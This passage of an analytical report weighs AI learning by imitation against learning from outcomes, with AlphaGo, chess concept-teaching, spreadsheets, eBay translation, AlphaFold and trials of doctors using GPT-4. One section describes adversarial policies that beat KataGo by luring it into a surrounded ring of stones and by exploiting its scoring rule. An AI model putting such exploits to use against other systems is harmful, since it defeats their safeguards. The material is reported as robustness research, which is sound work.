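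So AlphaGo Zero still learned by copying, but it copied its own search, which usually chose better moves than the network alone. Unlike a fixed record of human games, the search improved as the network learned from it.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves and winners of human games from KGS, rather than the moves chosen by search and the winners of self-play games. They tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games.

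| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 3 days | 3 days |
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winners of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours, and much better by the end |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse. Accuracy at predicting experts is therefore different from playing strength, although among networks that all learned from human games, the more accurate ones had usually played better. The move the self-taught network rated highest still matched the professional's about half the time, even though its training included no human games, so professionals had evidently found much of the same knowledge for themselves.

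The figures for predicting winners, which come from the paper's results table, need some caution because Silver and colleagues write in the main text that the human-trained network predicted winners better than the other network.

This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the report's question, but the two kinds of training differed in more than their source. The human games were a fixed set played by amateurs, while self-play produced 4.9 million games in three days. The researchers also gave the winner's identity only a hundredth of the normal weight when training on human games, to prevent memorisation. The experiment therefore compares self-play with the human games that were available, and doesn't show how a network trained on millions of professional games would do.

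AlphaGo Zero's best-known result, a 100–0 win over the version that had defeated Lee, is weaker evidence about human data because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design were worth about 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it had the same design and learning method but started from human games and kept some hand-written features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training.

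Starting from human games was therefore unnecessary, but it didn't stop Master from becoming far better than any human. The 89–11 result might be due to some lasting harm from that start, the hand-written features, or a difference in training.

Search remained essential. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The rating without search was slightly lower than that of the complete system that had beaten Fan Hui.

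During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals had developed, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn about ladders, chains of captures that run across the board and that beginners learn early. Byrnes has this sort of development in mind when he says that imitation could not have started Go from nothing. DeepMind then applied a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

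### What people learned from the programs

If professionals can learn what Go programs discover through self-play, the programs also raise the standard of human play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for this improvement in 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice, and treated a smaller gap as a sign of a better move.

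"Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty" found that professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had not appeared earlier in the record, and this novelty became more closely associated with quality. This suggests that players were doing more than refining old habits.

The study compares different periods, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes in professional training. It also used a program to score moves, so players who had memorised openings from similar programs would score well even if they didn't understand them. Good moves still win games, though, even when the player can't explain them.

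Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested teaching more directly, using chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they searched AlphaZero's network for ideas absent from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was just below 2700.

Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers, $z$. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and similar lines that it rejected. They then looked for the simplest set of weights, $v$, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as each rejected one at every step:

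$$\min \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected lines, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (For an idea about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) Each solution is a candidate for what the researchers call a concept.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it could pick it up from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

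The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move before retreating it to a better square. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight there. The detour mattered because the pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back material, failed. One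 grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a new puzzle afterwards.

Judging by the percentages, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the new puzzles may have been easier, and players might improve just from seeing how AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues checked for the second possibility when they taught the concepts to a neural network, by also training it on other AlphaZero positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The results still suggest that people can learn some of what a system has learned from outcomes, which would narrow the gap between the system and a team that studies it.

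### An amateur beats a superhuman program

A system can be far stronger than every human and still have a weakness that a human can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. The new program learned by playing repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched for a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

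The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

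The attacker beat KataGo but was otherwise a terrible player and lost to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the attacker would have to rank above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned to use the trick himself by studying the attacker's games. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. A computer had helped him prepare, much as home preparation helped the winners of the first freestyle chess tournament.

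His wins show that a team can gain a lot from knowing where a system fails, not that amateurs understand Go better than KataGo does. A person working with KataGo could let it choose nearly every move and step in only when a ring began to form, which could make the pair harder to beat than KataGo alone. But that person would need to know about the weakness, and years of human play had not revealed it. Self-play had probably missed it because the pattern seldom came up.

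The attack has been hard to defend against. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried further training on constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but a newly trained attacker could still beat each of them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

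### What other fields lack

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it needed the exact rules of Go, which let its search calculate with certainty which position would follow any move. A medical program can't calculate a patient's response to a drug with that certainty, so a search through possible treatments would depend on a model of the patient that might be wrong.

Practice games were also quick and harmless. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. If each game had been a month's treatment for one patient, the same amount of experience would have required 4.9 million patients, and many of the earliest would have received almost random care.

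Go also has a clear winner, but developers of Go programs still had to choose their rules with care. Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones cannot be saved. Programs in training use a stricter rule that counts every stone left on the board. Wang and colleagues exploited this rule in an earlier attack. They tricked KataGo, playing without search, into ending games while a few hopeless enemy stones remained in its territory. The attacker won 99.9% of those games, most of which human players would have awarded to KataGo. In work such as writing a legal brief or advising a patient, people may disagree about what counts as success, so it is even easier to choose the wrong reward.

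Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, argued for learning without human data because expert knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". But many fields where expertise is scarce also lack quick, reliable results, so developers there may still have to copy experts. AlphaGo's first network shows that such a copy can fall far short of the best experts.

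## Technologies that opened new activities: spreadsheets, machine translation and protein structures

An AI that imitates experts might change what people do if it makes expert work cheap, even if it falls short of the best experts, as AlphaGo's first network did. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the gains from such imitation are limited, however good it is.

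He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job his fellow Greeks did. The machines herded sheep, made pots, wove tunics, repaired carts, and burned incense and chanted for the sick. The Greeks could have lived in leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far worse than ours.

### The Daedalus argument

The argument has three premises, the first of which Brynjolfsson leaves unstated.

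1. The machines do the work that people already do, and this doesn't lead to anything new.
2. More of the same goods is worth less and less. Few people want a thousandth clay pot, even if it is free.
3. Most of the value that economies have created since ancient times came from goods and services that even kings lacked, and not from cheaper versions of old ones.

Brynjolfsson concludes that automating existing work is worth less than using machines to do something new. He wants AI developers to stop measuring their systems against human performance and aim for things no human could do alone.

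People would almost certainly tire of pots, but it is less clear that most value came from new goods, because that depends on how we describe the goods. In the book that Brynjolfsson cites for this premise, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that an hour's work in the 1990s bought about 350,000 times as much light as it did in early Babylonia. We could describe the electric lamp as a new good or as a cheaper source of an old one, light. A large enough fall in price can also amount to a new activity, since nobody in Babylonia could have afforded to light a whole city all night.

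The weakest premise is that automating existing work leads to nothing new. Brynjolfsson's list of five jobs leaves out inventing, but some Greeks designed ships and tools, and Daedalus was a famous inventor. If Daedalus's machines did every job, they would have invented things too. Brynjolfsson writes elsewhere in the essay that tools for invention would speed up the growth of our abilities, so he would probably accept that automating inventors is different from automating potters.

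A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people needed $T_0$ years to get from ancient to modern technology, and that a share $s$ of this time went on things that machines can't hurry, such as waiting for crops to grow. If machines do the rest $k$ times faster, the whole process takes

$$T=T_0\left(s+\frac{1-s}{k}\right).$$

With $T_0=3{,}500$, $s=0.1$ and $k=1{,}000$, the Greeks would have reached modern technology in about 353 years. If half the time couldn't be shortened ($s=0.5$), they would have needed about 1,750 years. Both values of $s$ are made up, and the calculation assumes that the machines could invent everything that people later invented.

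That assumes a lot about a machine that only copies. A machine that learned from Greek potters' pots would keep making Greek pots, but if it also tried changes and kept those that made the pots leak less, it would be learning from outcomes and could improve on the potters. The Daedalus argument is therefore fairly strong against pure imitation of routine work, but much weaker against systems that can also experiment.

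Machines can also lead to something new without inventing anything themselves. People who no longer have to do a job, or pay someone else to do it, can attempt things they previously lacked the time or money for. The Greeks would have had all day free, and some of them would surely have used the time to try things.

### How automating one person's task can help another

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation*, a reply to Brynjolfsson, that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation", because a machine that takes over a rare skill can open a job to everyone who lacked that skill.

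In their model, a job has two tasks, and each unit of output needs one unit of both:

$$Y=\min(y_1,y_2).$$

Only specialists do task 1 well, but anyone can do task 2. In an example with one specialist and two other workers, each has two hours and could earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere. The specialist spends an hour on each task and produces 1 unit. The other two are too slow at task 1 for any firm to hire them, so each earns 0.6 in other work.

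Then a firm buys an AI that does task 1, so all three people can spend both hours on task 2. That would give 2 units each, but suppose that splitting the job between person and machine loses 30% of the output, and that the AI costs 40% of what is left. Each worker then brings in $2\times0.7\times0.6=0.84$. The two non-specialists gain, and the three people together bring in 2.52, up from 2.2. The specialist loses if their pay was close to the full value of their work. If the specialist had been the only worker, the AI would have reduced the total from 1 unit to 0.84.

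These figures are only an illustration, and the workers benefit fully only if their employers and the AI's owner don't keep the gains. Agrawal and colleagues accept that AI owners might have enough market power to keep them.

The model is a good answer to Brynjolfsson's other worry, that automation will deprive workers of income and bargaining power. It answers the Daedalus argument less completely, since its workers still make the same product. One example in *The Turing Transformation* has the same limitation, because it shows many more people becoming able to do an existing job, driving passengers across town. London taxi drivers typically study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and digital maps now give the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people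 drove for Uber by 2023.

To answer Daedalus, we need cases in which cheap expert work led to something that nobody had been doing.

### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet used to be a large sheet of ruled paper. An accountant filled in a company's costs and revenues by hand, and if one figure changed, someone had to recalculate every total that depended on it. In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of a program that would do this automatically. He and the programmer Bob Frankston released it in late 1979 as VisiCalc.

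Bricklin and Frankston gave VisiCalc the layout of a paper ledger, and users typed in the formulas themselves. The program did not learn from experts or from outcomes, and a clerk with a calculator could have done every sum in it. VisiCalc is therefore a clean test of what happens when a machine only does existing work.

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed some early spreadsheet users for *A spreadsheet way of knowledge* (1984). One was Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati who mostly served small businesses. Before he had a spreadsheet program, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet if a client asked what would happen to a billing plan when the interest rate rose from 15% to 18%. He told Levy that he used to spend 20 hours on work that a spreadsheet let him do in 15 minutes.

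This is 80 times faster, and it changes which questions are worth asking. Suppose a client wants to see every combination of five interest rates, five prices and five wage levels, which makes 125 versions of the plan. At 20 hours each, they would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 31 hours, and in practice much less, because most of the work is setting up the first version.

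Levy found that people did start asking such questions. Dick York, a property investor in California, used a spreadsheet to see which of his buildings weren't bringing in money, something he said he had always tried and failed to work out by hand. Frankston said people now felt obliged to calculate what they used to guess. Spreadsheets also caught on well beyond business. According to Goldstein (2015), in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, doctors used them for anaesthesia calculations and a casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines.

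Levy writes that large companies already did "what if" modelling on mainframe computers, but only their data-processing staff could run the models. For those companies, the spreadsheet was mostly a cheaper and more convenient way to do this modelling. For York and for Jackson's clients, who had no mainframe, routine modelling was a new activity.

It is less clear whether it led to better decisions. A model's results are only as reliable as its assumptions, and Levy points out that spreadsheets hid the formulas behind the results. He cites a Texas oil and gas company that lost millions of dollars on an acquisition and blamed errors in a spreadsheet. His evidence also comes mainly from enthusiastic spreadsheet users, and he did not compare them with similar businesses that had not adopted spreadsheets.

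People sometimes use employment figures to show the wider effect of spreadsheets. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* reports that the podcast Planet Money counted 400,000 accounting clerk jobs lost in the United States since 1980 and 600,000 accountant jobs gained. Official figures for broader groups moved in the same direction. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by major occupation and sex, 1983 and 2002 annual averages*, clerical and administrative staff fell from 16.3% of workers to 13.3%, while executives, administrators and managers, a group that included accountants and management analysts, rose from 10.7% to 15.1%.

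These numbers are consistent with the idea that easier calculation raised demand for people who could decide what to calculate, but they are weak evidence for it. The number of clerical workers grew from 16.4 million to 18.2 million, but the whole workforce grew faster. Population growth, rising demand and broad job titles all make it hard to trace a change in employment to one technology, according to an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of full-time bookkeeping clerks also fell by 12% between 2000 and 2003, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series of American employment data. VisiCalc was by then more than twenty years old, so something else must have contributed to the fall.

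Levy's interviews are better evidence of a new activity than any of these job counts, which don't show changes in what people do within an occupation. An accountant who spends the morning testing 125 versions of a plan, for example, is doing something that few accountants did in 1975.

### Machine translation on eBay

Machine translation is closer to imitation, because translation systems learn from texts that people have translated. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, studied what happened when eBay introduced such a system. From May 2014, it translated the searches of Spanish-speaking shoppers in Latin America into English, and the titles of American sellers' listings into Spanish.

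The researchers could not simply compare exports before and after the change, since eBay's trade might have been growing anyway. They compared the growth in American exports to the affected countries with the growth in exports to other countries over the same period. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\log Y_{ct}=\beta D_{ct}+\alpha_c+\gamma_t+\varepsilon_{ct},$$

where $Y_{ct}$ is exports to country $c$ in month $t$, and $D_{ct}$ is 1 if the new system was in use there and 0 if it was not. The term $\alpha_c$ allows for lasting differences between countries, $\gamma_t$ for changes that affect every country in the same month, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ for everything else. The effect of translation is $\beta$.

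If exports to the affected countries rose from 100 to 122 while exports elsewhere rose from 100 to 110, the estimated effect would be $1.22/1.10-1$, or 10.9%. These export figures are invented, but 10.9% is the researchers' published estimate. In their 2018 working paper, they had estimated a 17.5% increase, which is the figure Agrawal and colleagues quote.

The method works only if exports to both groups of countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If eBay had improved its delivery service to Mexico in the same month, the estimated effect of translation would have included some of the resulting sales. But the increase was larger for listings with more words in the title and for less experienced buyers, as we would expect if translation was the cause.

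Sellers could have hired translators before 2014, but most did not because a translation would have cost more than it earned. Suppose a translator charges 15 cents a word, so a ten-word title costs $1.50. If one listing in 200 finds a Spanish-speaking buyer and the sale earns the seller $5, the translation is worth an average of 2.5 cents. The price would have to fall by a factor of 60 for the seller to break even. Translating shoppers' searches would be even harder, because a translator would have to be available whenever someone typed into the search box.

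A professional would probably have translated almost any single title better than the machine, but the machine could translate millions of titles that were not worth a professional's time. Translating all of them was a new activity, although what followed was more of an existing kind of trade.

However, eBay was already using Microsoft's Bing Translator for the same purpose before the new system, so the 10.9% measures the effect of replacing one machine translator with a better one. The effect of having translation at all could be considerably larger. Bing's translations already cost very little, so price was not the only obstacle. Some buyers evidently didn't find what they wanted, or didn't trust what they read, until the quality improved.

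### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape is much harder. The most common method is to produce and purify the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. This can take months or years. Stephen Burley, who directed the American branch of the Protein Data Bank, and his colleagues put the average cost at about $100,000 per structure.

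Specialists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since 1971. DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. John Jumper and colleagues described the second version in *Nature* in 2021.

AlphaFold begins by searching databases for related sequences from other species, which contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives in evolution only if the other changes to fit, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures and predicts a position for every atom. It then runs several more times, each time with its previous prediction as part of the input. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is, on a scale from 0 to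 100.

The developers first trained the network on the experimental structures. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the highest-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that specialists had measured. The results depended on the proteins rather than on the specialists' judgment, so calling this imitation of experts would be misleading. No biologist can look at a sequence of 300 amino acids and say where each atom will go. AlphaFold resembles Meta-DENDRAL in learning from measurements. It is probably also the clearest working example of Yudkowsky's point that predicting a record can be harder than writing it.

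AlphaFold also had an unusually good baseline for what experts could do with computers. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP invite research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The groups may use any software and their own judgement, and usually have about three weeks for each protein.

One measure of error is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted positions $x_i$ and the measured positions $y_i$ of $n$ points along the chain, once one structure has been laid over the other as closely as possible:

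$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-y_i\|^2}.$$

AlphaFold's median error at the 2020 contest was 0.96 ångströms over the best-matching 95% of each chain. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The next best group's median error was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind's researchers intervened by hand for a few proteins, so the winner was to a small extent a team of experts working with a computer, but their interventions cannot explain most of a gap that size.

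In July 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded a free database of AlphaFold's predictions to over 200 million structures. Determining that many by experiment would cost 20 trillion dollars if each structure cost 100,000 dollars. Laboratories were adding roughly 14,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank at the time, and at that rate the work would take about 14,000 years. The AlphaFold network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the search for related sequences.

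The 20 trillion dollar figure overstates what the database is worth. Many of the proteins are close relatives of one another, some of the predictions are poor, and nobody would have paid to determine most of these structures. Databases such as ModBase also already offered millions of predicted structures, which programs had modelled on related proteins with known shapes. AlphaFold's biggest advantage was with proteins that had no such relative.

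For a biologist who wants the shape of one protein, AlphaFold can be a much cheaper alternative to an experiment. The new activity is comparing structures on a scale that experiments alone would not allow. In 2023 Inigo Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues developed a program to sort the entire database by shape. They found 2.3 million groups with at least two members. Of these groups, 31% resembled nothing biologists had already described, but these contained only 4% of the proteins. They also found human immune proteins that seem to have distant relatives in bacteria and similar microbes. Shape can reveal such a relationship after the sequences have changed too much to show it.

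Nobody could have done this study with the Protein Data Bank, which held around 200,000 structures, heavily weighted towards proteins that laboratories had chosen to study. Another group, led by Janani Durairaj, used the AlphaFold database to look for protein families that biologists had missed. One family looked like a toxin and its antidote, and the researchers confirmed this in the laboratory.

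That laboratory test was necessary because a predicted structure is a hypothesis, and how much it needs checking depends on its use. When DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, AlphaFold was confident about the positions of 58% of their amino acids. This was a big advance on the 17% that experiments had covered, but the predictions were little help for the remaining regions, some of which have no fixed shape for any method to find.

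High-confidence predictions can be wrong too. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data and found that many matched very closely. But roughly a tenth of the parts predicted with the highest confidence had substantial errors, and sometimes whole sections of a protein were at the wrong angle to each other. Errors of that size matter a great deal to a chemist designing a drug to fit a particular pocket in a protein.

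Proteins also change shape when they bind to other molecules, but the 2022 database mostly gives a single shape for a protein on its own. The version of AlphaFold behind it doesn't reliably predict what happens when a mutation changes one amino acid, which is often what a doctor or geneticist wants to know. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins combine with drugs and DNA, but researchers still need experiments to check a particular prediction.

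### New kinds of work since 1940

Three technologies can show that cheap expert work sometimes leads to new activities, but not how often. Brynjolfsson supports the Daedalus argument with a broader figure, writing that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He cites a 2021 draft by David Autor and colleagues.

The final version, *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, states that most current employment is in job specialities introduced since 1940. A speciality is much narrower than an occupation. The researchers compared successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms, and counted a title as new when it first appeared. The 2010 edition added wind turbine technicians, for example. The census does not report how many people hold each title, so the researchers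 estimated the numbers from broader occupations.

The result is strong evidence that economies have not grown only by doing the work of 1940 more cheaply. It is less precise as a count of new activities. The 2010 edition also added sommeliers, who had been recommending wine long before the Census Bureau listed them. The index can also miss new activities, such as when an accountant takes up spreadsheet modelling but keeps the same title. And it counts workers, not the value of what they produce, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in living standards came from new goods.

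Autor and colleagues also looked for the causes by comparing the wording of patents with job descriptions. They classed an invention as automation if its patent resembled descriptions of workers' tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled descriptions of what an occupation produces. New job titles appeared more often in occupations with a lot of augmentation and less often in those with a lot of automation. This supports Brynjolfsson's view that automation and augmentation have different effects.

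It is weaker evidence against Agrawal and colleagues, because the gains they describe may occur in a different occupation from the one a machine takes over. Automatic translation is bad for translators' jobs, but it benefits an eBay seller in Ohio, whose job title stays the same. New titles also appeared where demand grew for other reasons, so technology does not account for all of them.

The figures also come from a period when most new work needed people because no machine could do it, so they don't guarantee that people will do the new work AI makes possible. For example, sorting 200 million protein structures by shape was a new activity, and a program did it.

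## Medical diagnosis: doctors, models and doctors using models

In diagnosis, researchers can test a doctor, a model, and a doctor using the model on the same cases. Graders can score an answer without knowing who wrote it, and a biopsy or blood test often shows which diagnosis was right. The MYCIN study compared a program only with doctors working without it, but several recent trials also include doctors who use the model.

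Most of the systems in these trials are general language models. They presumably learned from medical textbooks, journal articles and published cases, and their developers trained them further using people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI, which developed most of the models in this section, hasn't reported training GPT-4 on what happened to patients after treatment, so GPT-4's medical knowledge probably comes almost entirely from imitation. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its later models, o1 and o3, to work through problems step by step, so it's harder to tell how much of their results to attribute to imitation.

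### Doctors with and without GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4, and everyone could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference work UpToDate. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the answers.

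For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave points for each part.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors who could also use GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of doctors runs from −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 may have helped a little but probably not a lot. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors with usual resources. The interval for that estimate is much wider, from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4's score comes from only three runs through six cases.

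Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors didn't know how to get good answers from GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors received no training, and five of the 25 given GPT-4 had never used it before. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial didn't test any of these explanations, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

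The scoring may have helped GPT-4 too. It gave points for complete lists of findings, which a program can write in seconds but a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut short. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 made the right diagnosis 92% of the time.

Doctors don't always fall so far behind the model they are using. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar trial in which 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five cases. The median scores were 34% for doctors with usual resources, 41% for doctors with GPT-4, and 42% for GPT-4 alone, as reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026). They then ran the same cases through o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-preview scored 89%. On the diagnostic cases from the first trial it scored 97%, which wasn't significantly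 better than GPT-4's score.

### When overruling the model helps

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 100 patients before seeing the other's answers.

| First opinions | Patients |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis, right | 66 |
| Same diagnosis, wrong | 4 |
| Different diagnoses, model right | 19 |
| Different diagnoses, doctor right | 9 |
| Different diagnoses, both wrong | 2 |

The model diagnoses 85 patients correctly and the doctor 75. If she sees the model's answers and always accepts them, she will also get 85 right. If she overrules the model in a random half of their 30 disagreements, she can expect to get 80 right. But suppose she overrules it only for ten patients whose symptoms she knows unusually well, and she is right about seven of them and the model about the other three. Together they then get 89 right, more than either does alone.

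In general, if she overrules the model in a share $o$ of all cases, and in those cases she is right with frequency $p_d$ and the model with frequency $p_m$,

$$\text{team accuracy}=\text{model accuracy}+o\,(p_d-p_m).$$

The formula doesn't include the doctor's overall accuracy, so a doctor who is worse than the model can still improve on it if she knows when to step in. As with choosing between chess programs, knowing when to do so gets harder as the model improves.

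*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, found that people working with AI did better than people alone when people were the stronger side, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone.

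One of the experiments shows why relative strength might matter so much. In the task described earlier, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with an AI that scored 73%. The same experiment had people classify bird pictures with an equally accurate AI, and their accuracy rose from 81% to 90%. If the people's errors had been independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks therefore left room for people using the AI to beat the AI alone, but they did so only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

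Results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, although the gain is based on only 34 results and isn't clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The averages are therefore good evidence about people reviewing an AI's answers, but provide little evidence about divided work, such as a hospital where doctors examine patients and a model interprets the findings.

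### Training the doctors

If the doctors in the 2023 trial did badly because they didn't know how to use GPT-4, better software or training should help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested better software with 70 clinicians. Their version of GPT-4 compared the clinician's assessment with its own and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either group that used it. The new software seems to have closed most of the gap between clinicians and the model, but clinicians using it still didn't do better than the model alone.

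Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan and reported it in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specifies at least ten hours of training in writing prompts and evaluating the model's output. According to LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, the published results cover 58 doctors. Those who used GPT-4o scored 71% and those with conventional resources scored 43%.

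The trial can't show how much training contributed to the 28-point gain, because the doctors in both groups had taken the course. The American doctors also started from 74%, which left them less to gain, and they used an older model.

Training doesn't reliably protect doctors from the model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had 20 hours of training in AI and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group saw suggestions without errors, and the other saw suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Because the errors were planted, the trial doesn't measure how often a model makes them.

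Doctors therefore need to know which of the model's answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave trained doctors cues about when the model they were using, ChatGPT-5.1, was likely to be accurate. Scores rose by 7.6 points in a trial with 72 doctors. Such cues help by raising $p_d$ relative to $p_m$ in the cases where doctors overrule the model.

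The order of opinions may matter too. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to a model more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Such deference is dangerous when the model is wrong, but a doctor who disagrees with a much better model will usually gain by deferring.

### Microsoft's system against 21 doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared doctors with AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what those questions and tests would have uncovered. If a test isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible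 result.

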